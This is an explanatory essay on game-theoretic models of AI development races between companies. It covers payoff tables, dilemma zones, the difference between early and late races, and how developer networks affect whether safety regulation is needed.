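# Governing AI development races when transformative AI may arrive early or at an unknown date

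## What is an AI development race, and what does an early or uncertain timeline change?

An AI development race is a competition between companies or countries to build a powerful AI system, in which the reward for arriving first is large enough to tempt competitors to skip safety work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how many people in the United States believe that a race with China is already under way. Companies are also racing one another. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which means deliberately advancing AI capabilities more slowly than is possible, including by pausing, so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Several heads of rival companies backed him. But *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and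 Koh, 2026) points out that each firm may still reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead.

A rule that slows everybody at once is an obvious remedy, but it has drawbacks and, judging by game models of the race, helps only under some conditions. It is hard to say whether those conditions still hold when transformative AI may be near, or when nobody knows how near it is. This is partly because "short timeline" and "uncertain timeline" each cover several different situations.

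The goal of the race is transformative AI, which Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, defines as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. This is a very high threshold. Open Philanthropy charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the industrial revolution changed them far more than the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars did. A popular product, or even a large new industry, would not count. The game models leave out how AI would bring about such a change and represent transformative AI as a large prize for whoever develops it first.

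### Why both developers hurry

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100. Each can develop safely, by following precautions that make the work slower and more expensive, or unsafely, by ignoring them. If both make the same choice, they finish together and split the prize. If only one ignores the precautions, it finishes first and takes the whole prize. But an unsafe developer has a 40% chance of a disaster that wipes out its winnings, so on average it keeps 60% of them.

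| | B develops safely | B develops unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| A develops safely | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 0, B gets 60 |
| A develops unsafely | A gets 60, B gets 0 | A gets 30, B gets 30 |

A does better by ignoring precautions, whatever B does. If B develops safely, ignoring precautions raises A's result from 50 to 60. If B ignores precautions, doing the same raises A's result from 0 to 30. B faces the same payoffs, so both ignore precautions and each ends up with 30, when each would have had 50 if both had developed safely. Neither developer has misjudged the danger, since these figures already account for the 40% risk.

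The example simplifies the model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), which much of the later work builds on. It leaves out the income that developers earn along the way, the cost of precautions and the advantage of finishing sooner. As in the paper's main model, a disaster ruins only the developer that took the risk. The table doesn't include harm to the public, so the outcome in which both hurry may be much worse for society than 30 and 30 suggests.

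A real race also unfolds over time, which probably adds to the temptation to develop unsafely. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played a race over many rounds. Unsafe development brought them higher immediate payoffs and faster progress, while the risk of a setback built up and took effect only at the end.

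Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, call this pattern a race to the bottom on safety. They class it as a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if all cooperated but each party expects to do better by not cooperating. Drug companies also care about speed but do not all race to the bottom, they argue, because regulation, liability law and customers in older industries already make companies pay for more of the harm their products cause. They expect these pressures to be weaker for AI, because buyers can hardly judge how safe a system is and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it.

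All of this assumes that arriving first brings a large reward, which Askell and colleagues concede may not be true. A company that enters a market late can learn from the leader's research, and AI development may be a continuing effort to stay ahead, with no finish line. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) similarly criticizes the models for concentrating on winner-takes-all contests when laboratories could also cooperate, for instance on shared safety benchmarks. The models can show what follows if the prize is large and goes to the winner, but they cannot establish that either condition holds.

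### Payoffs, equilibria and imitation

The numbers in the table are payoffs. A payoff is a player's prize plus any income, minus any costs, averaged over the chance of disaster.

An equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. It need not be good for anyone, and a game can have more than one. The table has only one, in which both developers hurry and ignore precautions. If the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 60%, hurrying against a safe rival yields 40, which is less than the 50 from staying safe, so two safe developers have no reason to change. Against a rival that hurries, hurrying still yields 20 and staying safe yields nothing, so two developers who hurry have no reason to change either. Both outcomes are then equilibria, and which one the developers reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

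Evolutionary game theory, which biologists developed to study competition between animals, handles this by dropping the assumption that players calculate. It models a population of players who meet in pairs and occasionally copy one another, copying the more successful players more often. In the 60% case, if half of the population develops safely, a safe developer earns 50 in the half of its meetings that are with other safe developers and nothing in the rest, for an average of 25. An unsafe developer earns 40 in half of its meetings and 20 in the rest, for an average of 30. Unsafe development earns more, so it spreads, even though a population of safe developers would earn 50 each. At an 80% chance of disaster, the unsafe average drops to 15, and safe development spreads without any help.

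A dilemma zone is the range of conditions in which developers come to make the choice that leaves them collectively worse off, so regulation could help. In this example, a 40% or 60% chance of disaster is inside the zone, and an 80% chance is outside it because developers come to do what a rule would require anyway. A fuller model also has to count the benefit of reaching the prize sooner. Under some conditions, that benefit can make haste better for all the developers, and a rule against it would do harm.

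A handful of large AI companies may not behave like a population of imitators. Fudenberg and Koh instead assume two firms that look ahead and maximise their profits, and the key concept in that kind of model is equilibrium.

### Regulation is one part of governance

Regulation consists of binding rules and some means of enforcing them. Governance includes regulation, but also voluntary commitments, audits and agreements between companies or states. *A Framework for Responsible AI Systems* (2025) makes much the same distinction, between the formal rules of governments or regulators and the broader set of policies and practices organisations use to manage AI.

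The European Union's AI Act binds companies directly. By contrast, the AI recommendations from the OECD, the G20 and UNESCO address governments and create political commitments but no legal duties, as Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues explain in *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026). Governance without regulation is also common. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that ten of the twenty jurisdictions had no binding provision on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can serve many different uses.

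*Beyond Training* (2026) observes that existing voluntary frameworks, such as the commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023, rest on reputation, contracts and pressure between companies, and bind only those who sign. In the two-developer example, a promise that binds only A to safe development leaves A with a payoff of 0 if B hurries, whereas a rule that binds both gives each of them 50. Some governance can therefore exist without bringing the race under control. Voluntary measures can still help, since developers who trust one another may keep a promise that no court would enforce.

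### What nobody may know about the timeline

In the models, whether a race is early or late depends on money and the number of development rounds, not on calendar time. A round could last a week or a year. Han and colleagues compare the income developers earn per round with the final prize divided by the number of rounds. A race is early if the prize per round is much larger than the income, and late if it is smaller. With the prize of 10,000 and income of 4 per round that they use throughout, a race of 100 rounds is early because the prize averages 100 per round, and a race of a million rounds is late because the prize averages only 0.01.

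In its usual sense, an "uncertain timeline" means that nobody knows the date. Rendall and colleagues report expert estimates for human-level AI that run from "already here" to the middle of the century. But people can know roughly how long a race is likely to last without knowing when it will end. In *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), there is a fixed probability after each round that another will be needed. If that probability is 99%, the race lasts 100 rounds on average, although no one can tell which round will be the last. The experiment of Fernández Domingos and Han similarly had at least five rounds, then a 20% chance of stopping after each one. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which gives the same game to AI language models, puts the average length at nine rounds, so players could expect a short race even though they could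 not know when it would end.

An uncertain timeline can also mean that nobody knows whether transformative AI will arrive early or late, which is harder for a regulator than not knowing the exact date. Han and colleagues conclude that the exact timing is not crucial, but that it does matter whether the goal can be reached early or late, since the two kinds of race may call for different rules. A government loses little if it misjudges the length of a 100-round race by ten rounds, but if it cannot tell whether the race will last 100 rounds or a million, it does not know which rules to write.

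The danger of haste may also be unknown. This is uncertainty about risk rather than time, but arguments about AI often involve both. A developer might be confident of finishing next year and have no idea whether skipping its safety tests carries a 5% or a 50% chance of disaster. In the example above, the difference between 60% and 80% determined whether developers needed a rule at all, and a better forecast of the date would not show which figure was right. Han and colleagues connect this problem with the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's effects are hard to predict until it is well developed and widely used, by which time it is hard to control.

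### Two things that can shrink

The calendar window, which is distinct from the dilemma zone, is the time left for governments or developers to make and enforce rules before transformative AI arrives. It can be too short. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the law did not enter into force until August 2024. In 2019, Askell and colleagues warned that regulation and liability law might be too slow if AI progress became very rapid.

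A shorter timeline shrinks the calendar window but does not by itself shrink the dilemma zone. Suppose A and B learn that the prize is two years away instead of ten, and nothing else changes. The figures in their table stay the same, so they have the same reason to hurry and the same need for a rule, but less time to write one. If the news also means that far fewer rounds remain, a race that looked late may turn out to be early. A different dilemma zone then applies, but the early race's own zone is no narrower than before.

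In *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2022) adapted a model by Han and colleagues in which every developer competes with every other on equal terms. They gave some developers many more connections, and so more influence, than the rest. For early races, they found that the range of conditions in which regulation must be enforced is "diminished, but not completely eliminated". They concluded that "governance should still be prescribed" for an "early or otherwise unidentified" race. This conclusion groups early timelines with uncertain ones, which makes the two easy to confuse.

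The shrinking in that sentence came from the differences in influence, not from shorter timelines, since the early races that Cimpeanu and colleagues simulated ran for 100 rounds whether the developers were equal or not. They call a race "unidentified" when the number of development steps or the risk of disaster is unknown, so an unknown calendar date matters to the claim only if it leaves one of those two unknown. They write "regulation" in the finding but "governance" in the recommendation, which leaves open how much of the response has to be law. The recommendation for unidentified races also needs an argument beyond the finding, because a regulator that cannot tell which race it faces might impose a rule where it does harm.

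## When does a short race need regulation in the basic model?

Han and colleagues built the basic model to locate the dilemma zone. In a short race, this zone covers cases where the risk of disaster from skipping precautions is neither small nor very large. If skipping precautions makes development one and a half times as fast, the zone covers risks from about 33% to 78%. Two short calculations give these limits, but the calculations depend on assumptions that a real race may not meet.

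### How the race works

Two developers compete for a prize B, which goes to whichever finishes development first. In every round they also sell products based on what they have built so far, and they divide the income b in proportion to their speed. A developer that follows precautions pays a cost c each round and moves at speed 1. One that ignores them avoids the cost and moves at a speed s greater than 1. If a safe developer needs W rounds to finish, an unsafe one needs only W/s.

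In a race of no fixed length, W is the average number of rounds. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, gives W = 1/(1 − ω), where ω is the probability after each round that another will be needed.

A developer that ignores precautions runs two risks. One is a disaster in which it loses everything it has won. The probability of this is p_r for a developer that never follows precautions, and proportionally less for one that ignores them only some of the time. The other risk is that someone discovers the unsafe work, which happens with probability p_fo in each round. Customers then reject the product and the developer earns nothing for that round, but detection does not slow it down or take away the final prize.

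The table shows what a developer earns in one round, before counting the prize or the risk of disaster. The last column uses b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and p_fo = 0.5, the values Han and colleagues use for their early race.

| Own choice, rival's choice | Income in the round | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, safe (SS) | b/2 − c | 1.0 |
| Safe, unsafe (SU) | (1 − p_fo)·b/(s + 1) + p_fo·b − c | 1.8 |
| Unsafe, safe (US) | (1 − p_fo)·s·b/(s + 1) | 1.2 |
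| Unsafe, unsafe (UU) | (1 − p_fo²)·b/2 | 1.5 |

A safe developer earns more against an unsafe rival (1.8) than against a safe one (1.0), because the unsafe rival is caught half the time and the safe developer then has the whole market to itself.

Each developer follows one of three strategies for the whole race: always develop safely, always develop unsafely, or start safely and then copy its rival's previous move. Han and colleagues call the third strategy conditionally safe. The next table gives the average payoff per round for the strategy on the left against the rival strategy at the top.

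| | Always safe | Always unsafe | Conditionally safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | B/(2W) + SS | SU | B/(2W) + SS |
| Always unsafe | (1 − p_r)·(sB/W + US) | (1 − p_r)·(sB/(2W) + UU) | (1 − p_r)·[sB/W + (s/W)·US + (1 − s/W)·UU] |
| Conditionally safe | B/(2W) + SS | (s/W)·SU + (1 − s/W)·UU | B/(2W) + SS |

Two safe developers finish together after W rounds, so each receives half the prize, which is B/(2W) per round. Two unsafe developers also finish together, but in fewer rounds, so the same half prize is sB/(2W) per round. When a safe developer races against an unsafe one, the unsafe one takes the whole prize.

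With a prize of 10,000, a race of 100 rounds and a 60% risk of disaster, two safe developers each get 51 per round, and two unsafe developers each get 30.6. If an unsafe developer faces a safe one, the unsafe developer gets 60.5 and the safe one gets 1.8. These payoffs have the same structure as the simpler two-developer example, in which each side does better by hurrying, whatever the other does.

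### What developers copy

Han and colleagues model a population of 100 developers in which any two are equally likely to meet. From time to time, one developer compares its average payoff with another's and may copy the other's strategy. It does so with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β·d)), where d is how much more the other earns and β measures how strongly developers respond to that difference. At β = 0 they copy at random, and at high values of β they almost always copy whoever earns more.

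Suppose half the population always develops safely and half never does, with the 60% risk above. Safe developers get an average payoff of 26.4 per round and unsafe ones get 45.5. With β at 0.1, a safe developer that compares itself with an unsafe one copies it about 87% of the time, while an unsafe developer copies a safe one about 13% of the time.

Occasionally a developer also tries a new strategy at random. This is rare enough that one strategy usually takes over the whole population before another appears. Han and colleagues can therefore calculate what share of the time the population spends in each state, and treat the most common state as the behaviour to expect.

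A shortcut for comparing two strategies in a large population is to check which earns more when they are equally common. That strategy displaces the other more easily than the other displaces it. Game theorists call it risk-dominant, but the term does not refer to the risk of disaster.

### Two boundaries and three zones

In an early race, the prize per round is so much larger than the income that the income terms hardly matter, so both boundaries can be derived from the prize terms alone.

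Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if B/(2W) is greater than (1 − p_r)·sB/(2W). The prize and the number of rounds cancel out, leaving:

p_r > 1 − 1/s

In other words, the risk must be large enough to outweigh the gain from speed. With s at 1.5, the boundary is at 33%.

To find out when safe development spreads, compare the two strategies when they are equally common. A safe developer receives half the prize when it meets another safe one and almost nothing when it meets an unsafe one. An unsafe developer that avoids disaster takes the whole prize from a safe rival and half from an unsafe one. Across the two meetings it wins three times as much, and it wins it s times as fast. Safe development therefore spreads only if 1 is greater than (1 − p_r)·3s, or:

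p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)

When s is 1.5, this boundary is at 78%. The two boundaries divide early races into three zones, and the payoffs from the 100-round example show what can be gained or lost in each.

| Zone | Risk of disaster, s = 1.5 | Two safe / two unsafe developers, each per round | Effect of a safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation zone | Below 33% | 51 / 68.9 at a 10% risk | Makes the developers worse off |
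| Dilemma zone | 33% to 78% | 51 / 30.6 at a 60% risk | Makes them better off |
| Compliance zone | Above 78% | 51 / 7.7 at a 90% risk | Changes little, since safe development spreads anyway |

When the risk is 10%, a rule that enforced safety would reduce developers' gains by about a quarter. This is why Han and colleagues warn against regulating every short race.

The dilemma zone narrows as the speed advantage grows. Its width is 2/(3s), where s is how many times faster development goes without precautions. If skipping precautions makes development only 10% faster, the zone runs from 9% to 70%. If it makes development three times as fast, the zone runs from 67% to 89%. A small advantage is enough to win the whole prize but brings it forward only slightly, so developers take large risks for little collective gain. Even precautions that barely slow developers down may therefore need enforcement.

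### What happens as the race gets longer

The boundaries above apply to very short races. For longer races, the income terms must be included again. The figures below are illustrative calculations from the published payoffs, not results that Han and colleagues report. They compare developers that are always safe with developers that never are, using B = 10,000, b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and p_fo = 0.5.

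| Average rounds | Prize per round | Safe development is better for all developers above | Safe development spreads above | Between the two boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 33% | 77% | Developers take too much risk |
| 1,000 | 10 | 33% | 69% | Developers take too much risk |
| 10,000 | 1 | 33% | 33% | The zone has closed |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 33% | 3% | Developers are too cautious |

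Shorter races therefore widen the range of risks at which safety rules are needed, from 36 percentage points at 1,000 rounds to 44 at 100 rounds. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2022) similarly told general readers that the races due to end soonest will be the most important to regulate.

In the longest race, by contrast, which lasts 100,000 rounds, safe development spreads at a 20% risk even though it leaves developers poorer. Two unsafe developers earn 1.26 each per round, while two safe ones earn only 1.05. But when the strategies are equally common, safe developers average 1.43 and unsafe ones 1.17, largely because safe developers take over the market whenever an unsafe rival gets caught. Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator should encourage risk-taking in this part of a late race, for example by monitoring less.

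The lower boundary stays at 33% in every row only because, with the values chosen, two unsafe developers earn 1.5 times as much as two safe ones both from the prize and from the income. The zone's complete closure at 10,000 rounds is also partly a coincidence. If the safe developers are conditionally safe, the upper boundary falls more slowly, from 77% at 100 rounds to 71%, 43% and 21%, so a small zone remains at 10,000 rounds.

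Even with no monitoring and developers that never change course during a race, the zone narrows as the race lengthens, from 34–78% at 100 rounds to 49–64% at 100,000. The finding that the zone narrows is therefore more reliable than the exact point at which it closes or reverses.

In all these cases, the result depends on the size of the prize per round relative to income. If income and safety costs both rise tenfold in a 100-round race, the boundaries are exactly those of the 1,000-round race. Developers that already earn a lot from current products therefore have less reason to risk everything for the prize, even if the race will end soon. Making each round shorter in calendar time, with the same prize and the same income per round, would leave every figure in the table unchanged.

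### Why retaliation and monitoring fail in short races

In many repeated games, players cooperate because each can punish a cheater by no longer cooperating. The cheater gains once and then loses in every later round. The conditionally safe strategy applies this idea to the AI race, but in a short race the punishment comes too late.

Suppose one developer ignores precautions from the start, while its conditionally safe rival follows them in the first round. The unsafe developer moves 1.5 steps and the rival moves one. From the second round the rival also ignores precautions, so both move at the same speed and the unsafe developer stays half a step ahead until it takes the prize. The rival's retaliation can affect only the unsafe developer's income from each round, which is tiny compared with the prize.

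The difference is clearest without monitoring. In a race of 100,000 rounds, always-safe developers displace unsafe ones only if the risk of disaster is above 64%, whereas conditionally safe developers do so above 28%. Reciprocity helps in the long race because most of the money comes from the many rounds along the way. In a race of 100 rounds, the thresholds are 77.5% and 76.9%, so reciprocity makes almost no difference. These figures are again calculated from the published payoffs, which leave out the conditional strategy's risk of disaster even after it begins to ignore precautions. Including that risk raises the strategy's threshold in the 100,000-round race from 28% to about 53%, so reciprocity helps much less than the published payoffs suggest.

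Monitoring has the same weakness if a developer that is caught loses only its current income. In the 100-round race, raising the chance of detection from zero to certainty lowers the upper boundary only from 77.5% to 76%. Han and colleagues also tried a harsher penalty, under which a developer that is caught loses its income for many later rounds. The early-race results did not change, since the developer could still win the prize. They conclude that policy in a short race has to control the speed of development. A fine on current sales would do little unless it also slowed the developer or put the prize at risk.

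### More than two racers, and disasters that spread

The appendix to the paper extends the race to N developers. The lower boundary stays at 1 − 1/s, because a group that is entirely safe and a group that is entirely unsafe both divide the prize equally. The upper boundary rises to:

p_r > 1 − 1/(N·H_N·s)

Here H_N is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/N. With two developers, N·H_N equals 3, which gives the earlier formula. With five, N·H_N is about 11.4, and the dilemma zone at s = 1.5 runs from 33% to 94%. As the number of developers grows, the upper boundary approaches 100% and the compliance zone shrinks toward nothing.

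This happens because a safe developer wins a share of the prize only if everyone else in its group is safe too. A single unsafe developer takes the prize from all the safe ones, and a larger group is more likely to have an unsafe member. With five serious competitors, a regulator could not count on the danger alone to make them careful, even if the risk of disaster were 90%.

Han and colleagues also considered disasters that harm the safe developer as well as the unsafe one. This has almost no effect on the early-race result, and the boundaries stay where they were. A safe developer facing an unsafe rival has already lost the prize, so a disaster can take only its small income from each round.

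In a late race, that income makes up most of what a safe developer earns. If a rival's carelessness may wipe it out, the developer gains less from being careful, so unsafe development spreads more widely. Developers in late races tend to be too cautious, so this shift moves them towards the choice that pays them more, and the late dilemma zone shrinks.

### How much depends on winner-takes-all

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* objects that several AI systems may coexist, for example by specialising in different fields or selling at different prices. A simple extension of the model shows how much this matters. Suppose a safe developer that finishes behind an unsafe one still receives a share v of the prize, and the winner gets the rest. Ignoring the income per round, the upper boundary becomes:

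p_r > 1 − (1/2 + v)/(s·(3/2 − v))

When v is zero, this is the original boundary. With s at 1.5 and a quarter of the prize going to the slower developer, the boundary falls from 78% to 60%. If the two split the prize equally regardless of who finishes first, the boundary falls to 33% and the dilemma zone disappears. This extension is illustrative and not part of the published model, but it suggests that a second prize can considerably reduce the need for rules without eliminating it.

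Han and colleagues list other simplifications in their model. It leaves out the possibility that the race might take longer if unsafe work is discovered, or that public distrust might delay the final product. It also treats artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can perform a broad range of intellectual tasks, as the goal of a single race, though reaching it may require solving several problems that take different lengths of time. Because of these factors, a race that looks short in the model could turn out to be longer.

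### Whether developers behave as the model predicts

The compliance zone depends heavily on imitation. In the 100-round example with a 90% risk of disaster, two unsafe developers each earn 7.7 per round. One that switched to safe development alone would earn only 1.8, because its rival would take the prize. Two firms that each calculate their best response could therefore remain unsafe, even though each would earn 51 if both switched.

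By the same calculation, both-safe and both-unsafe are equilibria at any risk from about 66% to 98%. In Han and colleagues' population, random experiments and copying eventually move developers from unsafe to safe development if the risk is above 78%. A few large companies may be too few, and have too little time, for this to happen. They might still need a rule in the compliance zone, or at least a way to assure one another that they will all switch to safe development.

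Some experimental evidence suggests that higher risk alone does not make people careful. Fernández Domingos and Han ran their two-person race with the same speed advantage of 1.5 and set the maximum risk of a setback at 10%, 60% or 90%. If the early-race boundaries applied directly, 60% would fall in the dilemma zone and 90% in the compliance zone. But participants often developed unsafely at both levels, and at about the same rate. Their separately measured attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either.

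Across 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, people were more likely to ignore precautions if their opponent had just done so. Those who were behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the full statistical analysis, the basic effect of race position was only just significant when the researchers took first-round choices into account, and not significant when they left them out. Both findings came from exploratory analyses after the researchers' planned predictions had failed.

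Fernández Domingos and Han then fitted an evolutionary model to the results. They added a strategy missing from earlier models, which begins unsafely and then copies the opponent. When developers respond strongly to payoffs, this strategy does best at a 60% risk, while the one that begins safely does best at 90%. But the version of the model that best matched the participants had weak imitation and much random behaviour. The experiment suggests that real behaviour would change gradually with risk rather than switching suddenly to safety at 78%. It does not directly test the early-race boundaries, however, because it had its own payoffs and its participants were individuals, not companies.

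### Whose gains and losses count

The innovation zone depends on how Han and colleagues measure welfare. They use the developers' average payoff per round, so winning the same prize in two-thirds of the time is worth one and a half times as much. This makes sense if a developer that finishes early can immediately begin another race of equal value, but less so for transformative AI, which may arrive only once.

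If only the total prize mattered, two unsafe developers would gain nothing by arriving sooner, and any risk of disaster would make them worse off than two safe ones. The lower boundary would fall to zero and the upper one to 67%, whatever the speed advantage. Earlier arrival probably has some value, for instance if the technology cures diseases, so the correct boundaries may lie between those given by these two ways of counting.

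A larger omission is harm to people outside the race. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* partly defends the focus on private risk by arguing that many of the most severe dangers may fall first on an AI system's developers and immediate users. But others may suffer too, and the shared disasters modelled in the appendix affect only the competitors.

The model can be extended to include outsiders. Suppose a disaster costs them H, in the same units as the prize, and a race between two unsafe developers causes this loss with probability p_r. The expected benefit to society is then (1 − p_r)·B − p_r·H, and it arrives s times as fast as the safe developers' prize. Leaving out the small income per round, safe development is better for society if B is greater than s·[(1 − p_r)·B − p_r·H]. This gives a new lower boundary:

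p_r > (1 − 1/s)·B/(B + H)

This extension is illustrative and does not appear in Han and colleagues' paper. If outsiders lose nothing, the lower boundary stays at 33%. If they lose as much as the prize is worth, it falls to 17%, and if they lose nine times as much, it falls to about 3%. The upper boundary stays at 78% because the developers do not bear the extra loss and so have no new reason to be careful. A 10% risk of disaster is in the innovation zone if only developers count, but well inside the dilemma zone if outsiders lose nine times the prize.

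Outsiders may also benefit if the technology succeeds. If they gain G, B + G replaces B in the formula, and the boundary rises again. The case for a rule at low risks therefore depends on how the public harm from a disaster compares with the total benefits of success, including the developers' profits.

The same loss matters much less in a very long race. With H equal to the prize, the lower boundary in the 100,000-round example falls only from 33% to 32%, because the developers' income over so many rounds is far larger than the prize. Only a much greater public loss would reverse the advice to encourage risk-taking in such a race.

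The Collingridge dilemma still applies, since a regulator would have to estimate the risk and the speed advantage before good data exist. But how precise those estimates must be depends on how much a disaster would harm outsiders. If that harm would be nine times the value of the prize, a regulator facing an early race with s = 1.5 need not know whether the risk is 10% or 50%, since a safety rule would help in either case.

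## Does regulation become unnecessary when some developers have more influence?

In the basic model, every developer is equally likely to compete with and copy every other. In reality, a large company may compete in a dozen markets and have many imitators, while a start-up may compete in only one and have none. Cimpeanu and colleagues studied whether such differences could steer developers towards safety without regulation. Their paper, *AI Development Race Can Be Mediated on Heterogeneous Networks*, appeared as a preprint in December 2020 and in a journal in 2022.

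The early-race dilemma zone shrank mainly at higher risks, so the part that still needs regulation lies mostly at lower risks. However, this reduction depends on the assumption that a developer with more rivals can win more prizes, which is a poor fit for a contest with a single prize.

### Who competes with whom

The study keeps the payoffs of the basic model and changes only which developers race each other. Each developer is linked to some of the others, its neighbours. It races each neighbour separately, adds up the results, and can copy only its neighbours. The study compared four networks.

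| Network | Developers | Links |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 100 | Everyone competes with everyone |
| Square lattice | 1,024, on a 32 × 32 grid | Each developer has four neighbours |
| Scale-free, low clustering | 1,000 | Four on average, but a few developers have many |
| Scale-free, high clustering | 1,000 | As above, and two neighbours of a developer are often neighbours of each other |

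In a scale-free network, most developers have only a few links, while a few hubs may have dozens. In the low-clustering version, the Barabási–Albert model, developers join one at a time, and each links to two existing developers, favouring those that already have many links. In the high-clustering version, the Dorogovtsev–Mendes–Samukhin model, each newcomer picks an existing link at random and connects to the developers at both ends, which forms a triangle. Hubs also grow in this version, because a link picked at random is more likely to lead to a developer with many links.

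Each developer starts a simulation with a randomly assigned strategy, either always safe or always unsafe. One developer at a time then compares its total payoff with that of a random neighbour and may copy the neighbour's strategy. The researchers set β, the strength of the response to payoff differences, to 1. In an early race, totals often differ by tens or hundreds, so developers nearly always copy a neighbour that earns more and almost never copy one that earns less.

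Early races lasted 100 rounds and late races lasted a million, with the same prize and income as in the basic model. The researchers averaged 25 runs for each combination of settings and repeated this on ten networks of each scale-free type.

### What the networks changed

The lattice made almost no difference. A little safe development appeared near the top of the early-race dilemma zone, where the fully connected population had none. Giving each developer eight neighbours instead of four did not change this. Having only a few rivals each therefore does not remove the dilemma if all developers have the same number.

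On the scale-free networks, safe development spread in early races over a much wider range of risks, especially with high clustering. The improvement was greatest in the upper part of the dilemma zone. At risks of 65% and 78%, hubs were clearly more likely to be safe than most of the population. At the low end of the zone, the networks did not improve the outcome, and Cimpeanu and colleagues write that regulators would still have to constrain developers there.

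Developers tend to be too cautious in late races. Those on scale-free networks took more of the beneficial risks without encouragement, so very little intervention remained necessary. But they sometimes also developed unsafely when safety would have been better for all of them.

### How a hub can spread safety

The published payoffs suggest why hubs matter. The table gives a 60-link hub's total payoff per round in an early race with a 50% risk of disaster, where unsafe development is one and a half times as fast as safe development. These figures are illustrative calculations, not simulation results.

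| | Half of its neighbours are safe | All of its neighbours have copied it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe hub | 1,584 | 3,060 |
| Unsafe hub | 3,416 | 2,295 |

A neighbour with only two links can earn at most 151, so it will copy either hub. The safe hub then earns more, because it shares prizes it used to lose, while the unsafe hub earns less, because it has no safe neighbours left to beat. If the two hubs are linked and compare their totals at this point, the unsafe one copies the safe one. If they compare earlier, the safe one copies the unsafe one, so the process can also fail.

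Nothing similar happens on a lattice, where no developer has enough links to earn more than its neighbours whichever strategy it follows.

A hub's neighbours will rarely all match it, since they also copy one another. The next table shows how many mismatches a safe hub can tolerate. It assumes that both hubs have the same number of links and the same share of mismatched neighbours.

| Risk of disaster | Safe hub, per link, all neighbours matching | Unsafe hub, per link, all neighbours matching | Share of mismatched neighbours at which the safe hub loses its lead |
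|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 51 | 45.9 | 5% |
| 50% | 51 | 38.3 | 15% |
| 65% | 51 | 26.8 | 32% |
| 78% | 51 | 16.8 | 52% |

At a 40% risk, safety is only slightly better for the group, and the unsafe hub does better than the safe one if even a few neighbours differ from their hub. At 65%, the safe hub does better until almost a third of the neighbours differ. This probably explains why the networks helped most at high risks and why the lower part of the dilemma zone still needed a rule.

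### From a smaller zone to a recommendation

For early races, the argument behind the recommendation by Cimpeanu and colleagues is fairly direct:

1. In part of the dilemma zone, developers remain unsafe even on the scale-free networks, although they would all earn more if they were all safe.
2. A regulator can rely on hubs alone only if it knows that the race is outside that part.
3. To know this, it would need good estimates of the risk, the speed advantage and the network, which it is unlikely to have in advance.

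The conclusion applies to early races in general. A regulator that somehow knew that the risk was high and the network was highly clustered might be able to leave a particular early race unregulated.

The argument for regulating unidentified races depends on another premise, because a safety rule could do harm if the race turns out to be late. Either a missing rule would have to be worse than an unnecessary one, or some kind of governance would have to do little harm where it isn't needed.

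The researchers note that the dangers may be existential, but that stifling innovation could be nearly as harmful, given what advanced AI might do for healthcare and other problems. They therefore do not simply assume that a missing rule is worse than an unnecessary one. They also call insight into the type of race "paramount", so the governance they have in mind may include finding out which type is under way.

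None of the simulations by Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues includes a regulator that is unsure which race it faces. Each run has a fixed number of rounds and a fixed risk, and the researchers introduce uncertainty only when they interpret the results. Their conference summary, *Network Diversity Promotes Safety Adoption in Swift Artificial Intelligence Development*, extends the recommendation to an "uncertain timeline to reaching transformative AI". The journal article's wording, which refers to development steps and risk, is closer to the evidence.

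### Making the best-connected developers permanently safe

Cimpeanu and colleagues looked for governance that would do little harm in the wrong race, so they made some developers permanently safe. These developers never copy anyone, but others can copy them. The researchers chose the most connected developers first, as a regulator might if it could supervise only the most influential companies.

In an early race with a 50% risk, which is inside the dilemma zone, fixing the hubs sharply increased safe development across the population, especially when clustering was high. Also fixing developers with a medium number of links helped less, and the improvement soon levelled off. When the researchers fixed the same top 10% of developers in reverse order, starting with those with a medium number of links, safety rose much less sharply. The hubs' position therefore mattered more than the number of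 developers fixed.

In an early race with a 10% risk, where haste is better for the developers, fixing the hubs reduced unsafe development only gradually, and most other developers continued as before. The researchers take this as a sign that regulating hubs could prevent much of the danger in an early race while doing little harm if the risk turns out to be low.

The policy does little harm to the population as a whole, but the hubs lose a lot. In this low-risk race, a permanently safe developer earns a published payoff of 1.8 per round from each unsafe rival, whereas two unsafe developers earn 68.9 each. A large company is unlikely to volunteer for this, so the policy would have to compel or compensate it.

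In a late race, placing one permanently safe developer at the largest hub was usually enough to make the whole population of 1,000 safe. This helps when the risk is 30%, because safety is then the better collective choice. When the risk is 10%, it eliminates risk-taking that would have benefited everyone, along with the advantage that the scale-free network had brought.

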